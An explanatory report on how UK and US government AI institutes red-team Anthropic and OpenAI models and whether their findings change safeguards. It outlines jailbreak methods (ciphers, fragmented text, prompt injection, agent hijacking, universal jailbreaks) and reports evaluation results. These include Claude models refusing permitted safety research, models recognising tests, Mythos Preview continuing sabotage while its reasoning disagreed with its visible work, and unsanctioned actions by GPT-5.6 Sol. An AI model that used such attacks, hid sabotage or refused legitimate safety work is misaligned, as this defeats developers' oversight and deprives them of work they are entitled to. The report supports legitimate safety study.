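# How government AI risk research reaches AI developers and universities, and whether it changes how models are built

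## How governments study AI risk and pass on what they find

Since 2023, several governments have set up research teams to study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The two that deal most closely with the companies building it are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was renamed in autumn 2026. Both test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for abilities that could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. They also examine safeguards, which are any measures to stop misuse or harm, whether developers train them into the model or build them around it.

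Neither body can order a developer to change anything, or even to hand over a model for testing. Their findings change AI models only when developers decide to act on them. Much of this exchange is private, so outsiders have to judge whether government research has made a difference from scattered evidence, such as a line in a company's documentation or an official's remark to a reporter.

### The two institutes

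The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. When the institute's future chair arrived in Whitehall in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed only one AI researcher, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By May 2024 the team had more than 30 technical researchers. The institute now has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and remains a research organisation within the department. It is not a regulator, but it works with developers and others "to affect how AI is developed".

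The American body, now on its third name, began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department set it up inside its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) announced that the centre would stay within the agency and act as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation.

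The same body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An Associated Press story of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), confirms that the centre was CAISI "until recently". NIST's page doesn't date the change, but the evidence places it between 29 September and 12 October 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records. It requires every executive department and agency to write "superintelligence" or "SI" instead, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence*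 (2017), was last edited on 30 September, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the centre's new name by 12 October.

The order is almost certainly the reason. The centre's job description has hardly changed, except that "commercial AI systems" in the 2025 announcement is now "commercial SI systems". Nearly all of the centre's published work carries the name CAISI, which is still the more convenient of the two names.

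CAISI is small and has had an unsettled year. ABC News reported that it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which would put AISI's at around $80 million. One director took the job in April 2026 and left within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since. In October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to its science adviser and its national cyber director. Two former officials gave the Associated Press a similar account the following month, describing the arrangement as informal. CAISI is formally part of a standards agency with a long tradition of technical independence, but it seems to be moving closer to the president's staff.

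CAISI lacks the legal power of the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards that manufacturers must meet. CAISI can test AI models only if developers give it access, and it cannot set binding standards. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and the review of new models that the administration set up that summer is voluntary. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains that the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models under that scheme.

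The administration finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that a nonprofit sued for key documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then withheld them. Outsiders therefore know that American companies submit models for testing, but little about the terms.

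### What the testing agreements provide

Some of those terms are public because CAISI and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced their agreements with individual companies. The institute announced the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum that set out how the institute would get access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements to their models, in close collaboration with its British partner.

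On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that CAISI had by then renegotiated its two earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. Like the earlier ones, the new agreements cover testing before release (pre-deployment testing), assessment after release and joint research, and they also allow work in classified settings. Experts from several agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which focuses on national security.

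NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently supply versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary commercial model will refuse many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it for help with a weapon learns very little about what the model knows. Removing the safeguards exposes the underlying ability. Testing the protected version then shows how much effort an attacker would need to reach that ability. A developer needs both results to judge whether its safeguards are strong enough for a model with that ability.

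CAISI said in the same announcement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that remained unreleased. That is a lot for a body of its size, but it is weak evidence of influence. The total appears to combine tests done before and after release, and the announcement doesn't break it down by company or describe what any developer did in response. The wording on developers' responses is also vaguer than in 2024. The earlier text included a commitment to give feedback on safety improvements, while the new one refers to "driving voluntary product improvements", which could mean almost any change to a product.

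British access depends on similar goodwill. At the Bletchley summit, eleven countries and the leading AI companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. By the spring of 2024, AISI had tested one frontier model before its release. The institute now says it has priority access to top models, and it has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. However, a White House request in September 2026 put British access to unreleased American models in dispute.

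### How findings travel

The most direct way for findings to reach a developer is a confidential report. Government testers red-team a system, which means they attack it with permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do. They tell the developer which attacks worked, so the developer can fix the weaknesses before anyone else learns of them. The reports are confidential because a full account of how to defeat a safeguard could also serve as instructions for attackers. Secrecy matters most for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. The public hears of the exchange only if one of the parties mentions it, often in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

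In joint testing, staff from two organisations work on the same problem and share methods as well as results. In spring 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum committing their institutes to compatible work on tests and standards. NIST's list of the centre's output includes a joint pre-deployment test with AISI from the Safety Institute period and another joint exercise under the CAISI name. Companies can be partners too. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of test tasks meant to help government agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

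Published research reaches the widest audience because developers can use it without signing an agreement with anyone. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published work in the journal *Science* on how AI models persuade people. It has also measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its maker cannot recall or patch it after release. AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Developers and governments can use such results to estimate how long a dangerous ability is likely to stay behind a company's safeguards, although the results don't show how to fix any particular model.

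This route has narrowed in the United States. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, cites another outlet's unnamed sources as saying that the administration told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. In August, members of Congress began asking about the lack of reports. The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but this seems too broad, since NIST's list has entries from the summer and autumn on two models from the Chinese company Z.ai and on new technical guidance. CAISI seems to have stopped reporting publicly on the leading models. Most of these are American, so those reports would have been the best public evidence of whether CAISI affects American developers.

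Software and funding reach people who would never see a confidential report. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that companies and universities can run evaluations themselves. It also awards grants to outside researchers, and CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. This influence is slow and hard to trace. A grant may lead to a method that a developer adopts from the scientific literature two years later, or help train a graduate whom the developer hires.

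Standards agencies traditionally produce technical guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability that a model gives someone over what they could do without it, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Other CAISI documents cover the statistics of model testing and how to prepare for incidents during training and evaluation. All of this guidance is voluntary, and developers can help shape the draft by commenting on it. CAISI also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, which provides for evaluation when the government buys AI for its own use. This may influence developers more than guidance does, because a company could lose a sale by doing badly in a buyer's test but loses nothing immediate by ignoring guidance.

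The International AI Safety Report is the most prominent review of the evidence as a whole. It came out of the Bletchley summit and is modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which surveys climate science for governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI provided its secretariat. An interim version, which involved representatives from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, appeared in May 2024, and the full report followed in January 2025.

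Independent experts write the report, and it makes no policy recommendations, so it can affect developers only indirectly, by establishing common ground. *Second key update* (2025), a summary of its findings by the Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that twelve companies published their own safety frameworks in 2025, but that they put them into practice unevenly and outsiders struggle to verify the commitments. It also reports that safeguards against misuse had improved but remained fragile against sophisticated attacks.

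### Why anyone takes part

Cooperation is voluntary, so the arrangement lasts only as long as each party benefits. Developers get skilled testers at no charge. They also get help with threats they cannot study alone, because much of what governments know about weapons and hostile hackers is secret. Classified testing and AISI's ties to intelligence agencies matter for this reason. In 2024, AISI's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A company that can say a government has tested its model also gains some credibility with customers and legislators.

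OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This may be because the company finds CAISI's testing useful, because it would rather deal with a friendly tester without legal powers than with a regulator, or both.

However, developers who allow testing risk delays when a few weeks' lead over a rival can matter commercially. They also risk leaks, which would be especially serious for a model without its safeguards, and bad publicity if the testers report a serious problem.

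Governments that test models before release see their abilities months before the public does. But an institute that needs a company's consent to test might soften its reports if harsh ones could delay or end its access to the next model, and outsiders would not be able to tell. Critics of CAISI's growing closeness to the White House told the Associated Press that they feared officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. These are predictions, and they do not show that anyone has changed a finding.

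The pressure still exists, and in CAISI's case it comes partly from the job itself. The centre tests American companies, but it also serves as their point of contact and represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. AISI faces a milder version of this tension. The 2024 progress report that described its testing work also promoted the AI sector's value to the British economy and warned that premature regulation could damage innovation.

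University researchers gain funding, and sometimes access to models and computing power they could not otherwise afford. In return, they may have to leave out details or let a developer or government body read a paper before publication. Some of these limits are sensible when the subject is how to misuse a model, but they make a lack of published problems weak evidence that researchers found none.

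### Telling influence from acknowledgement

With incentives like these, a statement that a collaboration was valuable carries little information. Four questions get further, and they apply to every case in the same way:

- What did the government body pass on, and by what route?
- What changed afterwards?
- Who says so?
- Would the change have happened anyway?

The third question matters because the developer and the institute both look good when their joint work appears to succeed. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between parties with opposed interests. An admission that embarrasses the speaker is stronger evidence, as is a retest showing that an attack that used to work now fails.

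The hardest question is whether this research changes how models are built, because large developers also look for flaws with their own red teams and paid outside specialists. If a company's staff had already found a flaw when the government's report arrived, the report may have made the repair more urgent or had no effect. A repair that closely follows a report and addresses the exact weakness it described is reasonable evidence of influence, though there is usually another plausible explanation.

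Changes also differ in how far they reach into a developer's work. From the shallowest to the deepest:

1. The developer cites a finding, for instance in a system card, and changes nothing else.
2. It fixes a particular flaw.
3. It redesigns a safeguard, for example by rebuilding a classifier, a separate model that reads requests and answers and flags or blocks harmful ones.
4. It alters training, so that the model itself behaves differently.
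5. It alters a release decision, by delaying a model, restricting who can use it or holding it back.

Deeper changes to a model are not necessarily more beneficial. A one-day repair could stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, while a change to training might affect only how polite the model is. Deeper changes are also harder to see. A company has good reason to mention a flaw it has fixed, but it may never tell anyone that it shelved a model after a confidential warning, so the public record probably leans towards small repairs.

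## Anthropic's misuse filters and Claude's behaviour under British and American testing

Anthropic has let both AISI and CAISI attack the filters it puts around its Claude models to stop misuse. AISI has also tested whether Claude itself would work against the people who rely on it. The filters have a longer testing record, and Anthropic has described in some detail how government testers broke them and how it responded.

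### How the filters work

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, but users can sometimes get past this training with a jailbreak. The company therefore added separate filtering models, called Constitutional Classifiers. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked Claude's answer. (The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the US nuclear agency is a different project.)

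The name refers to a "constitution", a written list of principles that defines which content to allow and which to block. The list allows a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company has Claude use this list to generate many example requests and answers, both harmful and harmless. It translates these into other languages, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers to tell the two kinds apart. It also adds a fixed set of ordinary queries so that the classifiers don't block too much. When a new type of attack appears, Anthropic can amend the list and generate new examples without waiting for real cases of misuse.

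In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters also raised computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one entry qualified as a universal jailbreak. The most successful approaches included using ciphers, replacing dangerous words with innocent ones, and planting instructions that mislead the system (prompt injection).

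Anthropic thanked AISI and two companies for red-teaming earlier prototypes, but didn't describe what any of them had found.

### What the government testers received

Anthropic gave more detail on 12 September 2025 in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The work began as consultations and grew into continuous testing. Both institutes examined several versions of the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and they kept testing afterwards.

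Anthropic gave testers prototypes of the filters before they went live, and versions of Claude that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack against an unprotected version and then refine it against progressively stronger protection. They could also compare answers obtained through a jailbreak with those from an unprotected version.

The testers also got design documents, a list of weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, and the detailed rules on which requests to block. They could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether each attempt came closer than the last. An ordinary attacker usually learns only whether a request got through. Anthropic was in touch with the testers every day during critical phases.

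A real attacker would have almost none of this access, so a successful government attack is poor evidence that criminals could have done the same. But such attacks are a quick way to find weaknesses before criminals do. The next day, AISI's post *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* supported Anthropic's account of the access, confirming that AISI had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

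### Repairs and a redesign

Anthropic listed five kinds of finding, including weaknesses to prompt injection, which it had patched. It improved detection in response to attacks that used ciphers and similar disguises, and made targeted changes to its filtering in response to attacks that broke harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. The testers had also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published its account.

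The remaining finding had a larger effect. Government testers developed a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so well that the filters' standard methods missed them. Anthropic reported that the discovery "prompted us to fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture" to deal with the whole class of weakness rather than just that one attack.

Anthropic didn't describe the new architecture at the time. It was probably an early form of the one *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, described four months later. The old filters judged requests and answers separately, so an answer that looked harmless by itself could pass even if the request gave it a dangerous meaning. The new "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the request.

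Cunningham and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the old filters, fragmented text and disguised answers, that closely match items on Anthropic's September list. They thank AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models, for red-teaming versions of the system. But they don't credit either government with finding those two weaknesses, or say that their design is the restructuring Anthropic announced in September. The link between government testing and the new design is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one.

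The attacks seem to explain the exchange classifier better than the later changes to the filters. The exchange classifier increased the computing needed to run the filters by about 50%, and Anthropic had little reason to accept that except for better protection. The later changes reduced the computing needed. A simple probe now reads Claude's internal activity while it answers, and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier. The complete system needs 3.5% of the extra computing that the old filters needed, and Anthropic reported that the system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic would have wanted those savings whether or not any government had tested its filters.

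The new filters also seem harder to break, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. Attackers hired to test the old filters found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, while those testing the final system found one weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four weaknesses on average, with a more than 10% chance of producing one or none. Two intermediate versions, which like the final system read requests and answers together, also had lower rates than the old filters, so luck is a less likely explanation. However, Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for one of these versions.

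Anthropic might well have made the smaller repairs without the government testing, because its public demonstration had exposed weaknesses to prompt injection, ciphers and disguised words seven months before the September account. The redesign is stronger evidence that the testing changed the system, because Anthropic ties it to a particular discovery by government testers. Another skilled team could have made the same discovery, but perhaps not as soon without the same access.

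Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, which chose what to disclose and had good reason to present the collaboration as a success. Both institutes endorsed it within two weeks. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" but, like AISI, refers readers to the companies' own posts for details. Both institutes benefit from looking useful, so their endorsements mainly show that they had no serious objection.

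Anthropic's admissions are stronger evidence, because it could easily have left them out. It said that one kind of attack had bypassed its early classifiers entirely, and that testers had recently produced a universal jailbreak that it was still working to address.

### Later tests of the filters

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that had defeated the filters. AISI had already warned Anthropic, which had developed measures against the attack. This time AISI published the failure itself, so the evidence that AISI discovered it doesn't depend on Anthropic.

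By June 2026 Anthropic was relying on filters to release a model it considered too capable to offer the public without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as the same model in two forms. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. It put Fable 5 on general release with extra classifiers for areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and when they flag a request, an older model usually takes over. The cybersecurity filter has the same two stages as the redesigned system. AISI and other outside organisations tested its robustness, and Anthropic concluded overall that breaking it was extremely difficult but possible. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 introduced the next version, in the same two forms.

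The US government applied export controls to both models three days after Fable 5's release. According to Anthropic's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code that demonstrated an attack. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

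Anthropic considered the bypass minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the lifting of the controls and two weeks of work with the company. That report supports the general sequence of events, but not the 99% figure or CAISI's verdict.

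Without the government, Anthropic would probably have made this change more slowly, or perhaps not at all, because it saw little danger in the bypass. But Amazon's researchers had found the flaw, and a legal order had taken Anthropic's newest models off the market, so CAISI's research seems to have mattered mainly in checking the repair. The episode may give government testers more influence in future, since Anthropic promised them expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their tests.

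Disputes over the severity of jailbreaks are common. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had also rejected a claim by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, tests unreleased models for many developers and has found the experience uneven. He complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen but contest the severity of findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee to act. He is criticising developers in general, but Anthropic has thanked FAR.AI for testing its filters. His criticism is also a reason for caution about Anthropic's September list, on which every finding led to an improvement. A list of findings that the company had decided not to act on would be more revealing.

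### Claude as a safety researcher

Filters can't help much if the model itself works against its developer. AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, including safety research, and a model could sabotage that work to avoid new restrictions. In November 2025, AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* presented tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for this kind of sabotage. Anthropic gave AISI access to the models' full written reasoning as well as their answers.

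In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed each model in a simulated AI company and asked it to help monitor or change another model's behaviour, or sometimes its own. Some tasks, for example, aimed to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, while others were routine, such as improving its mathematics. The researchers also varied whether the model worked alone or with a user. A second AI model played the user and made up the results of any commands. AISI built the tests on Petri, a free testing tool from Anthropic, so research was also passing from the company to the government.

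A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual, and Petri's simulations could look fake. AISI therefore imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and compared the results with records of its own staff using the real tool. On ordinary tasks the models could hardly tell the simulations from real use, and the best was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They could still recognise the sabotage scenarios when asked, partly because the stakes were much higher than in everyday work.

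AISI found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but people checked a sample and judged every case in it a false alarm. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. They objected to the aim of the research, to taking part in their own training, or to making broad changes without human approval. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, as did OpenAI's GPT-5, which AISI tested for comparison. AISI ran into the same problem in its own work. When a researcher asked for help with an experiment on whether models notice tests, Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after reading a written justification, and Opus 4.5 refused even then.

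An open refusal is much less worrying than secret sabotage, but it would still be a nuisance to a company that wanted to use Claude to make later models safer. The absence of sabotage is only modestly reassuring because, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge, a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of getting away with it. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of being tested in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, about half the rates for Sonnet 4.5.

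The refusals then largely disappeared. In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported almost no refusals from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI had tested before release. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest refusal rate on safety research of any model it had tested.

Claude's behaviour therefore changed in the direction AISI's results suggested, presumably because Anthropic changed its training. AISI probably wasn't the main cause. Anthropic described these refusals as a pattern it had been tracking itself, and researchers who use Claude for safety work would have encountered them without a government's help. AISI called the change an improvement but didn't claim credit for it. The June system card also quotes AISI's conclusions about Mythos 5's hacking ability, but Anthropic attributes its decision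 to add cybersecurity safeguards to the model's performance on "our evaluations".

Anthropic may have learned more from a newer AISI test. In the April study, AISI again found that no model started sabotage unprompted, but it also placed models in the middle of a task where the earlier reasoning and actions already showed an attempt at sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning did not match its visible work in 65% of cases, typically because it reasoned about sabotage but presented the work as harmless. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5–8%.

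Anthropic's own behavioural tests, reported in June, ranked the models in the opposite order. Mismatches between reasoning and output were much less common in Mythos Preview than in Sonnet 4.6. The two results are compatible, because Anthropic averaged over a wide range of situations and AISI looked only at cases where a model was already continuing sabotage. But a developer could easily miss a problem this specific in its own averages. AISI doesn't yet know what causes the problem.

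## OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5: from reported flaw to repair

OpenAI published its account of working with the two institutes, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*, on 12 September 2025, the same day as Anthropic published its own. It covers two projects from that summer. CAISI looked for ways to take over ChatGPT Agent, a new product that could browse the web and use a computer on someone's behalf, and OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them. AISI tried to get past the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping anyone make a biological weapon, which led to months of attacks and repairs.

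### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI had been testing OpenAI's models for more than a year, mostly for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology. In July 2025 it also began testing whether an outsider could turn an agent against its own user. Agents are tempting targets because they read web pages that strangers wrote, sometimes while logged in to the user's accounts. An attacker can hide instructions in a page for the agent to follow, a technique that security researchers call agent hijacking.

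OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent so that CAISI's team could learn how the system worked before attacking the released version. The team found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged in to.

At first CAISI thought attackers couldn't use the flaws because of other protections in the product. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's post, the story's main source, attributes it to CAISI.) CAISI then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the AI itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. It reported the attack immediately.

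OpenAI probably acted so quickly because the two flaws were in conventional software. Engineers can correct faulty code and check that the old attack no longer works, and blocking one step is enough to stop an attack that needs several. The repair did not make agents immune to hijacking, and OpenAI was still working on that problem a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of planted instructions in an automated test, up from 96.23%.

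Without CAISI, OpenAI would probably not have fixed these flaws so soon. According to OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent, the company's own staff and several cybersecurity organisations had tried before the launch to make the agent leak data by planting instructions. The flaws still reached the public product. An independent researcher or a criminal might have found them later.

OpenAI's admission that attackers could have impersonated its users is credible because the company had little to gain from making it. Its claim to have fixed the flaw in one day is more flattering to the company and is supported mainly by its own statement, since NIST endorsed OpenAI's account only in general terms.

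### AISI's attacks on the biological safeguards

AISI began its work in May 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to release more capable models. ChatGPT Agent was the first product OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities. A model at that level could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do so, but applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

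Those safeguards had several layers, starting with training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier then checked whether a conversation concerned biology and, if so, passed it to a reasoning model that could block dangerous content. Automated systems and human reviewers also looked for users who kept seeking dangerous information, and banned them. A useful jailbreak had to get past both the model's training and the monitors, ideally before OpenAI banned the attacker's account.

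OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of these safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and versions of its models that refused less. The testers could read the monitor's written reasoning, and OpenAI turned off some protections so AISI could test the others separately. AISI attacked each prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and as results came in, OpenAI built special configurations for AISI to test.

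The early rounds used o3, an older OpenAI model, with an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds, AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI reported in July that it had patched all seven and would give AISI the updated system for further testing. By September, AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

In testing GPT-5, AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making it less capable, but OpenAI's monitor flagged the resulting answers. One jailbreak got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published GPT-5's system card in August. The company argued that anyone developing that attack in practice would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

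OpenAI's other outside testers had not found an equally good attack on GPT-5. FAR.AI spent 80 hours over a week and found one possible way past the monitoring, but using it made the model's answers much worse. Nineteen testers with doctorates in biology reported 46 potential jailbreaks after about 380 hours. Only three of the jailbreaks produced specific information that OpenAI considered useful for weapons development, and the monitor would have blocked those. The comparison suggests that OpenAI learned something from AISI that it would not have learned from its other testers before the release. It doesn't prove that AISI's staff were better, because they had months to study the system and a great deal of inside information.

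### Three kinds of repair

OpenAI sorted its responses to AISI's reports into three kinds. The simplest were fixes to the product. AISI had tested the whole system as a customer would use it, and found configurations in which harmful material could enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Improving the classifier would not have helped, because this material never reached it, so OpenAI changed the configurations.

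Other reports led to fixes in how OpenAI enforced its policies. The company gives no examples, but presumably its software had failed to apply its written rules properly to some content they already covered. Such fixes make the system follow the existing rules without making them stricter.

OpenAI also trained its classifiers further in areas where AISI had exposed weaknesses. AISI had collected universal jailbreaks against the monitors, some by hand and some with automated tools, and OpenAI used them to improve the monitors and to measure the improvement. This kind of repair can stop a wider range of attacks than a configuration change, because a classifier trained on several attacks may recognise similar ones. It is also less certain to work, since the next attack may look quite different.

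All the changes OpenAI described making in response to AISI were to the system around the model. They included retraining the classifiers, an important safeguard, but OpenAI did not report changing GPT-5's own training.

### What the testers' success rates measure

The number of jailbreaks AISI found is a poor guide to how often criminals succeed because its testers had inside access, as they did with Anthropic's filters. They could read why the monitor had objected to each attempt, and OpenAI had turned off the system that would normally have banned them. An outsider might run out of accounts before finding the same weaknesses.

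CAISI's 50% figure is the success rate of one attack by specialists who had studied the product before its launch, so it does not measure the chance that an ordinary user would have fallen victim.

Privileged testing can also understate the danger in some respects. Attackers outnumber a small government team and can keep trying after its deadline. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, people who could never have found it can use it. Bans also do less to stop someone who keeps opening new accounts, a tactic on OpenAI's own list of threats.

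A better measure is how much harder it becomes for the same testers, with similar access, to find an attack. OpenAI reported that AISI thought the full moderation system had become substantially stronger over the summer. Towards the end, finding a universal attack that evaded all of it took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. AISI presumably accepted this summary, but neither organisation published figures for the effort needed at the start and the end.

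### New models, new jailbreaks

By 2026 AISI was also testing OpenAI's safeguards against hacking and still finding ways around them. In AISI's tests before GPT-5.5's release in April, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI then developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to OpenAI's system card, the jailbreak made the model give prohibited answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. AISI also published this finding, as Digital Watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

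OpenAI updated the safeguards several times in response, but the version it gave AISI for the final check had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the changes worked. Tests by other outside teams partly made up for this. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak it had verified from those tests. This is weaker evidence than another attempt by AISI would have been, because AISI had already broken an earlier version in six hours.

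For the next model, AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of testing and repair. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, the company reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round so far, often within hours. They appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and some worked throughout long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing attacks. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before the launch, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. (AISI also reported two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol during its tests of the model's hacking skills, according to OpenAI.)

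Despite AISI's success, the safeguards had improved by OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI estimated that those for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models. It had added classifiers that watch the model's internal activity and can interrupt an answer. It had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best attack from that search succeeded in 10% of test tasks at first and in none after further repairs.

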